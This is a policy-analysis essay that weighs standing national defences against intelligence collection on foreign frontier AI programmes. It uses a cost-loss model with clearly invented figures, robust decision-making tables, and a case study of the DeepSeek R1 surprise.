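# Standing AI defences or better intelligence on foreign AI: how the two investments compare

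## What the two investments are and why they compete

Governments have begun to plan for the possibility that a foreign country's artificial intelligence (AI) will improve suddenly and give that country, or someone who copies its work, a new way to do harm. An official can spend the next sum available for this on standing defence or on collection. A standing defence is a protective measure that a government keeps working all the time, so it works even if no one has warned of a threat. Collection means gathering information on foreign AI programmes from secret or open sources and analysing it. It might give a government enough warning to delay some of its spending until it knows the spending is necessary.

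The programmes in question build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The most immediate worry is computer security. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. A further worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, accept that nobody knows when or by what technical route AGI might arrive. They plan for it anyway, because governments that assumed it would not arrive would have no ideas ready if it did.

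### What each sum buys

Most standing defences are mundane. They include hardened networks, where administrators patch software quickly and limit access; teams that test AI models for dangerous abilities; on-call incident-response staff; stocks of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, in case AI helps someone make a pathogen; and crisis plans that officials have rehearsed. Some of these stop attacks. Others provide resilience, a system's ability to keep working through an attack or accident and recover from it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the Five Eyes agencies as saying, "It is not enough to have controls." Leaders must also be confident that the controls will work in a real incident.

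That confidence costs money every year. Stocks expire, skills fade, and equipment and plans go out of date, so the defence loses its effect, a process known as readiness decay. If a government sets up a response team in 2026 and then stops paying for its training, the team will stay effective for a few years at most.

Some standing defences are also no-regrets measures, steps worth their cost whether or not the feared threat appears. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, are looking for such steps against advanced AI. Their common finding, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, is that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. Backups that let a hospital restore its records are worth paying for even without a foreign AI breakthrough, because ordinary criminals also lock hospital computers. By contrast, money spent on a stock of vaccine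 against one engineered virus is wasted if that virus never appears. Scale also matters, since the tenth backup site adds much less protection than the first.

Money for collection pays for human sources, such as a willing insider at a foreign laboratory, and technical sources, such as intercepted messages and satellite images of data centres. It also pays for people who read papers, patents, code and job advertisements in the rival's language, and for technical analysts who can run a foreign model and judge whether a claimed result is real. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, hold that papers, patents and commercial activity already provide ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is sorting through them. If they are right, extra money may do more good paying engineers who read Chinese than buying another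 satellite. Private firms also do some of this work. The Washington Times (2025) names Strider, a strategic intelligence company, among those compiling evidence on China's preparations for advanced AI.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies published an advisory based on such work (NSA, 2026). They warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had accused three Chinese firms of this in February, Axios reported. Companies therefore held at least some of the evidence months before the agencies published theirs, so a government that wants better information on foreign AI may be able to get some of it from domestic companies.

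The official hopes collection will provide strategic warning, which is notice of a coming threat early enough to change policy, budgets or posture. The hit rate is the share of real threats for which a usable warning arrives in time. A false alarm is a warning that leads to costly action although no threat follows. Analysts who report every faint sign will raise both the hit rate and the number of false alarms, and any formula for comparing the two investments has to assign a value to both.

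Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Mobilisation time is the time between a decision to act and working protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry needs nine months to recruit, vet and train a response team, but the warning comes only six months before the harm. The team will be ready three months late. The ministry could pay for more intelligence collection in the hope of earlier warnings, or it could shorten the nine months by paying for surge capacity, meaning staff, contracts, plans and legal powers held ready so that it can expand protection quickly after a warning. Surge capacity usually costs less than a full standing defence, but it does little good without a warning, so it is worth more when the hit rate is higher.

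People who face the same event can also disagree about the lead time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice in its AGI crisis exercises depended on how much time each player thought the government had.

### Why foreign AI progress is hard to see in advance

A missile force needs test ranges and launch sites, which satellites can photograph. A finished AI model is a file, so engineers can copy, move or improve it without changing anything a satellite could see.

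Training a model is easier to spot than storing one. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would need so much computing power that rivals monitoring energy use would notice it. Rivals would also track well-known researchers, and even the Manhattan Project, America's secret atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, leaked through human sources. This is a good argument that rivals could detect a very large project, but a much weaker one that they could judge its results, because a data centre draws about the same power whether the model inside turns out brilliant or mediocre.

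Results can also depend on small changes of method. The Chinese firm DeepSeek startled Washington in early 2025 partly because, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, its engineers had fitted their software closely to the chips they could get, while foreign observers assumed that progress required better chips. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China, told The Washington Times that this should surprise nobody, because engineers under export controls will look for other routes. Someone who watches China by counting chips will miss those routes. In 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between models available from other firms. Sakana says the system matches Mythos, the Anthropic model that Axios calls the greatest cyber threat in the world. If the claim is true, a new capability can appear without a large training run for anyone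 to detect.

A laboratory can also use a strong model for its own research, or give it to its government, before outsiders can test it. Axios quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, as saying it is quite possible that Chinese developers "have things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence in that remark, and the difficulty is that an outsider would not expect to have any.

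Hidden models make the most popular measure of a rival's position unreliable. That measure is the capability lag, or how long one country's or group's models trail the best models on a given kind of task. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood put the general estimate of China's lag behind the United States at about seven months. Outsiders can base such an estimate only on what they can observe, so the true lag would be shorter if China had strong models in private use and longer if the United States did. A single figure also hides differences between tasks. In June 2026, according to Axios, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 placed second in one ranking of web-development skill, behind a model that Anthropic had just withdrawn from use.

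Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated, even though a bomb programme has reactors and factories to look for. With AI, observers may not even agree that anything has happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that people would recognise superintelligence late and in stages, so a warning officer who waits for one unmistakable event, like a bomb test, may wait too long.

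### The wonder weapon and the case for early plans

In the worst case there is no useful lead time. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that a company announces a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. The first of his five problems, which comes from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, is that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". Their example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", one that completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. The fear of retaliation that ordinarily restrains an attacker would be gone, and the owner would have a reason to strike before anyone else caught up.

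If the wonder weapon is a real prospect, the case for standing defence is stronger, because a government cannot mobilise after a strike has disabled its networks. But that does not settle the choice between the two investments. In his spoken remarks, Mitre also asked the government to understand the current state of the technology, look for possible paths to such a weapon, and have plans ready for contingencies, including China getting ahead. Searching for those paths at home also helps intelligence collectors know what to look for abroad.

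Mitre's own testimony gives a reason to doubt that surprise will be so complete. He notes that the history of military innovation suggests the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. Armed forces adopt technology slowly and in public view, through purchases, training and new units. If AI shifts power through adoption, lead times will be longer and intelligence collection will be a better investment. Much therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the breakthrough itself or from its spread through a rival's forces, and no evidence yet decides this. He adds that governments may act on what they believe about a rival's AI as much as on the facts. A misreading could set off an arms build-up or a pre-emptive move, which would do far more harm than funding a response team that sits idle.

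In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should plan before the course of AI is known. They say events set a leader's agenda more often than the leader does. The attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take, so they had to improvise. Since nobody can be certain of AI's path either, Chorev and Predd want leaders to work out the trade-offs and take practical steps now, whether they expect much from AI or little.

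Their three examples do count against relying on collection alone, since the trend was known and knowing it did not help much. Langan Riekhof and Lin list some reasons leaders fail to act on a warning: it comes too early, it concerns something that seems unlikely, more immediate threats crowd it out, or it does not fit their agenda. But the examples are all crises that happened. A fair test would also count the crises that governments prepared for and that never came, and what the preparation cost. An argument for having plans, which are cheap, also does not by itself justify costly defences. The official with the next sum to spend still has to decide how many plans to turn into staff and equipment.

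### What they compete for, and where each needs the other

The two investments most obviously compete for money, though they do not always draw on the same budget. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* argues that American intelligence agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats. If so, they could learn more about foreign AI by moving people from older targets, without taking money from AI defences.

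Cleared technical staff are harder to find than money. Someone with a security clearance who can judge what a frontier model is able to do could test models for a defensive team or study Chinese ones for an intelligence agency, but could not do both full time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which grew out of dozens of discussions with American security leaders, gives some idea of the shortage. It describes a national security community that is only beginning to understand what the technology implies.

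Leaders' attention is scarcer still, and a minister can't use the same afternoon for a briefing on foreign laboratories and a rehearsal of a crisis plan. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations in the same week as the Five Eyes warning.

Yet neither investment works well alone. A warning is useless to a government that has nothing to mobilise. In the Five Eyes statement, for example, the agencies gave a lead time of months and asked for resilience, which an organisation can strengthen that quickly only if it already has competent staff and working systems. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources or methods for their conclusion. It is therefore not obvious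 that their readers needed more spying.

All defences depend on some knowledge of the threat, but some need much more than others. A vaccine maker has to know the pathogen, and a model-testing team has to choose which abilities to test for. A backup, by contrast, works against almost any attack that destroys data, whoever wrote the code. Intelligence collection therefore adds most to the specialised defences, which are also the ones a government is most likely to regret buying if it guesses wrong about the threat.

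Expertise is useful for both defence and intelligence. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, urges the Pentagon to build its expertise and its capacity to absorb new technology now rather than later, because the future is so hard to predict. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* makes situational awareness, a government's grasp of what is happening in AI, one of its two core priorities for the United States. An official who cannot yet choose between defence and collection could reasonably hire people who are useful to either.

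### Why older cases matter

No AI case yet has a complete account of costs and results, because the events of 2025 and 2026 are too recent, intelligence budgets are largely secret, and nobody can say how much harm a given defence prevented. Older episodes have fuller records of what governments paid and what threat, if any, followed. These episodes include American reconnaissance of Soviet missiles, British and Australian defence planning on an assumption of ten years' warning, the Israeli alerts of 1973, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and the emergency stockpiles of the United States and Finland. But missiles and vaccines take years to build, while AI models can improve within months, so the older records are a better guide to the cost of readiness and false alarms than to how much notice a government will get of a foreign advance in AI.

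## A cost model for choosing between them

Weather forecasters have studied a similar choice for about a century. A road authority can pay to grit the roads tonight, or save the money and risk accidents if ice forms. In the cost-loss model, protection costs C, an unprotected event costs L, and the user wants the lowest average expense. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea to 1922. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a computer model that produces many possible forecasts at once, credits the cost-loss model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and uses it to judge what forecasts are worth.

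If the chance of ice tonight is q, doing nothing costs qL on average and gritting costs C whatever happens, so the authority should grit when q is greater than C/L. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.125 for C/L in winter gritting, so the authority should grit whenever the chance of ice is better than one in eight. For fruit growers the ratio is between 0.02 and 0.05, so they should protect their crop at a much lower probability.

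The same forecast can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. Richardson compared the money saved by using a set of five-day rain forecasts with the money that perfect forecasts would have saved. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the possible saving. Users with a ratio below 0.2 got nothing because protection was so cheap that they should always have had it, and those above 0.6 got nothing because it was so expensive that they should never have bought it. Intelligence on foreign AI has the same limit, since a ministry that should keep its networks hardened in any case saves nothing by learning when an attack is likely.

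### Building the comparison

The road example differs from the AI case in two ways. The authority gets its forecast free, while intelligence collection costs money every year. Grit also works equally well whether the authority spreads it every night or only after a forecast, while a standing defence and a hurried mobilisation may differ in both price and effectiveness. The comparison therefore needs more terms. The figures in the last column are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

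| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance in any year that the threat appears | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if the country is unprotected | $500 billion |
| S | Yearly cost of standing defence | $5 billion |
| e | Share of the loss that standing defence prevents | 0.5 |
| I | Yearly cost of collection | $1 billion |
| h | Hit rate | 0.4 |
| g | Share of the loss that a mobilised response prevents | 0.6 |
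| f | False alarms a year | 0.2 |
| C | Cost of each mobilisation | $4 billion |

Standing defence is the simpler case. The government pays S every year. With no protection it would lose pL a year on average, and the defence prevents the share e of that, so the average yearly cost is

S + p(1 − e)L

A government that relies on warning pays I every year for collection. It also pays C each time it mobilises. A real threat appears and produces a usable warning ph times a year on average, and false alarms add f, so mobilisations cost (ph + f)C. The response prevents the share g of the loss, but only when a warning comes, so on average it prevents the share hg. The total is

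I + (ph + f)C + p(1 − hg)L

Warning is cheaper when the second total is smaller than the first. The term pL appears in both and cancels out, which leaves the condition

S − I > (ph + f)C + pL(e − hg)

The left side is the money the government saves each year by paying for collection instead of defence. The right side is the resulting cost of mobilisations, both true and false, plus the extra harm that gets through if warning protects less well. If hg is larger than e, the last term is negative and counts in favour of warning.

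When the feared loss L is enormous, the last term in the condition outweighs everything else. The budget figures then hardly matter, and the government should choose whichever investment prevents the larger share of the loss. With the invented values of e and g, the hit rate h would have to be above 0.83 for warning to be the better choice. People who think that advanced AI threatens a nation's survival should therefore argue mainly about e, h and g, and much less about whether a response team costs four or five billion dollars.

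### A worked example

With the invented figures, standing defence costs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 billion dollars a year. Warning costs 1 billion for collection, 0.88 billion for mobilisations and 19 billion in remaining losses, or 20.9 billion in all. A government with neither would lose 25 billion. Either investment is therefore better than neither, but standing defence is cheaper than warning by 3.4 billion.

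Better collection could reverse the result. To find the hit rate at which the two cost the same, set both sides of the condition equal and leave h unknown:

4 = 0.8 + 0.2h + 12.5 − 15h

This gives h = 9.3 / 14.8, or about 0.63. Collectors now give usable warning of two threats in five. If they raised that to two in three, warning would be the cheaper protection.

A rarer threat would also reverse the result. Solving for p in the same way gives 3.2 / 131.6, or about 0.024, so warning is the better investment if the yearly chance is below roughly one in forty. This is because standing defence costs 5 billion even in a quiet year, while collection and false alarms together cost 1.8 billion. But if the chance falls below about 0.015, the government should buy neither, because warnings would then save less than 1.8 billion.

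Better intelligence collection sometimes cannot make up for a poor response. Suppose a hastily assembled team prevents only 30 per cent of the loss, so g is 0.3. Even with a hit rate of 1, warning costs 19.5 billion, against 17.5 billion for standing defence. Perfect warning is worth relying on only if the response prevents at least 38 per cent of the loss. On these figures, an intelligence agency has a weak case for more money until the response improves.

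In the example, a mobilisation costs less than a year of standing defence yet prevents more harm. That can be true if the mobilisation is short and aimed at the particular threat in the warning, as when engineers spend six weeks repairing one kind of software. A government that could keep up the same effort all year for 4 billion dollars should do so and count it as standing defence.

The figures also justify tolerating more false alarms than most officials would find comfortable. True warnings come 0.02 times a year and false ones 0.2 times, so only one warning in eleven, or about 9 per cent, is true. Under the weather forecasters' rule, adjusted for a response that prevents only part of the loss, a government should mobilise when the chance that the warning is true exceeds C/(gL), which here is 4/300, or 1.3 per cent. A minister should therefore act on every one of these warnings.

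### What a perfect warning would be worth

Economists define the value of information as the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the best available choice. A government should pay no more than this for collection. Without warning, the best choice in the example is standing defence, at 17.5 billion dollars a year. With perfect warning, meaning no misses and no false alarms, the government would mobilise only for real threats. Mobilising would cost 0.2 billion a year, and the government would still lose 10 billion a year because the response is imperfect. Perfect warning would therefore save 7.3 billion a year, and no collection programme that replaces the standing defence can be worth more.

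Real collection saves only part of this maximum. If the hit rate were 0.8 and false alarms stayed at 0.2 a year, the saving before paying for collection would be about 3.5 billion, nearly half of the maximum. At the original hit rate of 0.4 there is no saving, because a government would do better to ignore the warnings and keep its defences running. If the government means to do without standing defence, improving collection may therefore save nothing at first and a great deal later.

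These sums are averages, which suit a road authority that faces ice every winter better than a government that may face a disaster once. At the break-even hit rate of 0.63, standing defence and warning cost the same on average, but with standing defence a real threat always costs 250 billion. With warning, it costs 200 billion if the warning comes and 500 billion if the warning fails to come, as happens for more than a third of real threats. A government that could not survive a loss of 500 billion should pay extra for standing defence.

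Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates how concern about large losses changes the best use of warnings. In his example, the event happens on one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants the lowest average loss should choose a warning system that raises a false alarm on about 8 per cent of uneventful days, but one who wants to limit the losses of an unusually bad month should accept about 23 per cent. On the curve Stephenson uses, the higher false-alarm rate raises the hit rate from a little under half to about three-quarters. A government that relies on warning should therefore accept more false alarms if it is more concerned with limiting extreme losses than with minimising average ones.

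### Late warnings, false alarms and upkeep

The hit rate h counts only warnings whose lead time exceeds the mobilisation time. Suppose that analysts detect 70 per cent of threats, but three in seven of their warnings come less than nine months ahead, and the ministry needs nine months to build a response team. Then h is 0.4. If surge capacity cut the nine months to three, and six in seven warnings then came in time, h would rise to 0.6 without any new spying. In the worked example, that saves about 3 billion dollars a year before the cost of the surge capacity. That cost belongs in I because the government pays it whether or not a warning comes. A late warning may still help a little, and the formula can allow for this with a lower g for late responses.

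The formula also shows how many extra false alarms are worth accepting for a higher hit rate. In the example, raising the hit rate by ten percentage points saves about 1.5 billion dollars a year. Since each false alarm costs 4 billion, the improvement is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 0.37 false alarms a year, or about one every three years. If the hit rate doubled to 0.8 but false alarms rose from 0.2 to 1 a year, warning would cost 18.2 billion, still more than standing defence. Better sources or better analysts can raise the hit rate without adding false alarms, which makes them worth paying for.

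Rare events make the problem worse. Stephenson shows that as an event becomes extremely rare, warnings lower the average loss only if the system issues them much less often than the event occurs. He assumes that forecasts catch a shrinking share of events as the events become more extreme, which is typical of weather, but it is unknown whether this holds for AI. In the worked example, the agency warns more than four times as often as real threats occur and still saves money compared with doing nothing, because mobilising costs far less than the loss. If mobilising meant shutting down ports or banks, C would be far higher and the government could not afford so many false alarms.

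False alarms are also harder to count when the threat is an adversary, because a rival, unlike ice, may put off an attack when it sees defenders getting ready. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, point out that the public may then mistake a successful warning for a false alarm and respond less to the next one. An official who counts every warning that wasn't followed by an attack as false would overestimate f. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, find that such delays can leave both the expert and the decision-maker better off, because an expert who knows that delays will wear out the decision-maker's patience has less reason to exaggerate. Both papers study deliberate attackers, so their results apply to a foreign government holding a cyber weapon but have little bearing on a laboratory that makes a breakthrough on its own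 schedule.

Upkeep belongs in S. Suppose that $1 billion of the $5 billion pays for training and replacements, and a finance ministry cuts it. If the defence then loses a tenth of its effect each year, e falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in the first year, and the total cost rises only from $17.5 billion to about $17.8 billion. After three years, e is about 0.36 and the total is $19.9 billion. Readiness also decays on the warning side, as contact lists and emergency contracts go out of date.

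Benefits against other threats should be subtracted from the cost of a standing defence. If hardened networks save 2 billion dollars a year in losses from ordinary computer crime, the net S is 3 billion, and warning would need a hit rate of about 0.76, up from 0.63, to be the better investment. A defence whose net cost is zero or less is a no-regrets measure, and a government should buy it before weighing it against intelligence. Collection can also have side benefits. Analysts who follow Chinese laboratories may also help officials enforce export controls, and the value of that help should be subtracted from I. A fair comparison makes both deductions, though each agency will tend to count only its own side benefits.

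### Why the best budget is usually a mix

So far the government has had to choose one investment or the other. Suppose instead that it buys both, and that a mobilised response prevents 60 per cent of whatever loss the standing defence lets through. The yearly cost is

S + I + (ph + f)C + p(1 − e)(1 − hg)L

With the invented figures, this comes to 16.4 billion dollars, compared with 17.5 billion for standing defence alone and 20.9 billion for warning alone. Collection is a poor substitute for defence in this example, but it is worth adding because it costs 1.9 billion a year, counting the mobilisations, and prevents a further 3 billion of loss.

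The result depends on how much the two kinds of protection overlap. If the emergency team mostly repairs what the standing defence has already repaired, a warning might raise the protected share only from 50 to 60 per cent. The combination would then cost 18.4 billion, and standing defence alone would be better. An emergency plan should therefore concentrate on the harm that the standing defence is worst at stopping.

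Economists find the right mix by comparing what the next dollar would achieve on each side. Suppose both investments are in place and the government has another billion to spend. Spending it on defence would raise e from 0.5 to 0.55 and prevent 0.95 billion of loss a year. Spending it on collection would raise h from 0.4 to 0.6 and save 1.46 billion, after paying for the extra mobilisations, so the billion should go to collection. But returns diminish. A further billion might raise h only from 0.6 to 0.65, which saves less than 0.4 billion, so defence becomes the better purchase. If the total budget is fixed, the best mix is the one in which the last dollar on each side prevents the same amount of loss. If the budget can change, the government should stop spending when the last dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. Real budgets can only approximate this balance because some purchases, such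 as satellites, can't be divided.

*An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (Pinker, 2007) models a government that does not know when or where terrorists will attack and can respond by issuing warnings, deploying security staff, or both. Warnings cost little to issue, but false alarms make them less effective. Trained security staff can stop an attack themselves, but they are expensive and the government has to decide where to send them. Pinker sets the levels of both together, covering private warnings to security forces as well as public ones, and finds that warnings and deployments affect each other in complex and significant ways. If one department sets warning policy while another sets deployments, both policies are therefore likely to be wrong.

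Pinker's problem resembles the AI one most closely in how much the placement of defences matters. A guard at one railway station does not protect the next, just as a specialised AI defence does not protect against a threat it wasn't built for. Intelligence collection that helps a government place its defences therefore raises e as well as h, an effect that the formula for buying both leaves out. But Pinker's responses are short-term and use forces the government already has. His model has no nine-month wait to recruit guards, so it is less informative about warnings that arrive too late.

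Bakshi and Pinker later recommended separating warnings from deployments, so that a government could use either without the other. For example, a cyber agency could tell hospitals to test their backups this week without deploying the national response team. This lowers C for most warnings, which makes a given number of false alarms easier to tolerate.

### When nobody can estimate the chance or the loss

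A road authority has decades of records about ice, but there is no record of sudden foreign breakthroughs in AI from which to estimate p. Estimates of L range from a costly year for banks to human extinction. A critic can fairly say that a result calculated from guesses is still a guess, and that the decimal places make it look more precise than it is.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) bases its estimates on what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of national output a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile even with no weight on future generations.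 According to DT Next, his inputs included other people's rough guesses at the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and he admitted that the question had first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". He told Stanford GSB (2026) that he could not give the exact amount to spend, only that it was far above current spending. His work supports a larger total budget, but it does not help the official divide that budget between defence and collection, because he models the effect of spending in general.

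Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) argued in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* that it can be hard to judge a countermeasure without putting some figure on the risk. They were writing after the attacks of September 2001, when officials faced a very large number of possible attacks and suggested responses. An official who buys a response team but refuses to estimate p has still acted as if p were high enough to justify the team.

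The comparison also doesn't require exact estimates of p and L. In the worked example, they matter almost entirely through their product, the average yearly loss without protection. Standing defence beats warning when that loss is above about 12 billion dollars. Two officials who disagree widely about AI can still agree that the loss is above this threshold, and they would then both choose standing defence.

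Robust decision-making goes further by giving up the search for a best estimate. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised, methods that rely on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Analysts using his approach run a model with many different values, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and prefer a plan that does tolerably well across most of the values. The table does this on a small scale, with the other invented figures unchanged. Costs are in billions of dollars a year.

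| Yearly chance | Hit rate | Neither | Standing defence | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 45.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 21.6 |
| Most by which the plan exceeds the cheapest | | 28.4 | 8.4 | 17.0 | 4.0 |

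Buying both is the most expensive plan when the threat is unlikely, but it never costs over 4 billion dollars more than the cheapest plan. Warning alone is the best plan in one row but a very bad one in the row where the threat is likely and the collectors miss most of it. An official who will accept any plan within 5 billion dollars of the cheapest can buy both without deciding which row is correct.

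Philosophers call this rule robust satisficing (to satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough). *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the arguments for the rule and uses them to choose among several ways of stating it. The wording matters because someone still has to decide what counts as good enough and which futures belong in the table. If the official removes the two rows with a 10 per cent yearly chance, standing defence alone never costs more than 3.3 billion above the cheapest plan, and it does slightly better by this test than buying both. The official does not have to settle whether the chance is 1 or 5 per cent, but must still decide whether to take 10 per cent seriously.

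## The DeepSeek surprise and the case for more collection

DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, a general language model, at the end of December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1, the reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on several standard tests. It also said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments.

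Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief. Meyer (2025) reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that American shares lost over $1 trillion in value on 27 January. DeepSeek should have been an easy target for intelligence collection, since it gave its models away and talked to the Chinese press. If Washington missed DeepSeek, it could more easily miss a laboratory that was trying to hide.

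### Who was caught off guard

On the day of the market fall, President Trump told Republican lawmakers that the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called it "very unusual", according to NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies*. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Biden administration had "sat on its hands". But Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) noted that Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek had obtained some of Nvidia's better chips before the rules took effect. The Cipher Brief reported that senior policymakers from both administrations said they were surprised.

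When Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said "We got caught off guard", he meant a six-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, not DeepSeek. Newsio's *'Terrifying'* (2025), which reprints a CNBC report from December 2025, shows this. He sounded doubtful about DeepSeek. In the week of the market fall he asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

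OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to the company's Katrina Mulligan (The Washington Times, 2025). That estimate was roughly right by release dates, since R1 appeared a little over four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. But an official who heard it could still have had no idea which Chinese company would catch up, or how cheaply.

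### The signs in public

The Cipher Brief lists several signs that anyone could have found. Chinese newspapers had published glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, runs China's largest computing-voucher programme, which repays AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for computing power. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about DeepSeek's abilities more than once. In November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its website for the public to try.

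The Cipher Brief concedes that this list benefits from hindsight. Many young Chinese companies would have had flattering press and a large office, and most of them never surprised anyone. The vouchers identify a city but not a firm. An analyst relying on that evidence would have had to issue dozens of warnings. SemiAnalysis's articles and the preview were much better evidence because they concerned what DeepSeek could do, although the preview gave at most two months' notice.

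So the public record suggests a failure of analysis and attention more than of collection. Someone had to try the models, read the technical papers and explain to a busy official why cheap training mattered. Nearly four years before R1, at a hearing Warner chaired in April 2021, senators had already told intelligence chiefs to focus on China's technological advances, according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China's technological advances* (2021).

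*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) gives a reason even attentive analysts might have struggled. When two rivals are far apart, a rough estimate is enough to tell who leads. When they are nearly level, small changes in money, talent or supplies can produce a breakthrough that traditional sources don't show, and the paper uses R1 as its example.

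Outsiders can't establish how much the agencies knew about DeepSeek, because most of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, so parts of the government knew that it existed. The Cipher Brief infers from the policymakers' surprise that the agencies had not gone far beyond initial research. That is plausible, but policymakers would have been just as surprised if the agencies had written a good warning and nobody had read it. The government needs better analysts if the research was inadequate, but more reports would not help if good ones were already going unread.

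### What six months' notice would have allowed

If a reliable warning had reached the White House in July 2024, the obvious response would have been to tighten export controls on chips. But DeepSeek already had chips, so new controls might have slowed its later models without stopping R1.

With more warning, Congress could have started work earlier, but its response to the release suggests the extra time might not have helped. Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* describes Representative John Moolenaar calling for stronger export controls and Senator Josh Hawley introducing a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI. According to NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*, many people in Washington saw the model as a security threat but disagreed about how to respond. Congress might have spent another six months on the same argument. Federal agencies and congressional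 offices did ban their staff from using DeepSeek, but they didn't need advance warning of the model to do so.

Advance warning would probably have helped American AI companies most. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek might have exploited it. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that was true of R1, a warning could have led OpenAI to look for suspicious accounts and close them, which takes weeks rather than years. Closing the accounts would have delayed DeepSeek only if it had not yet collected what it needed.

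The fall in share prices is a poor measure of what a warning would have been worth, because a public warning in July would probably have brought the fall forward from January to July, and a secret one would not have changed when it happened.

In the cost model's invented example, if a mobilised response prevented a tenth of the loss, even collectors who never missed a threat would save the government only $0.5 billion a year.

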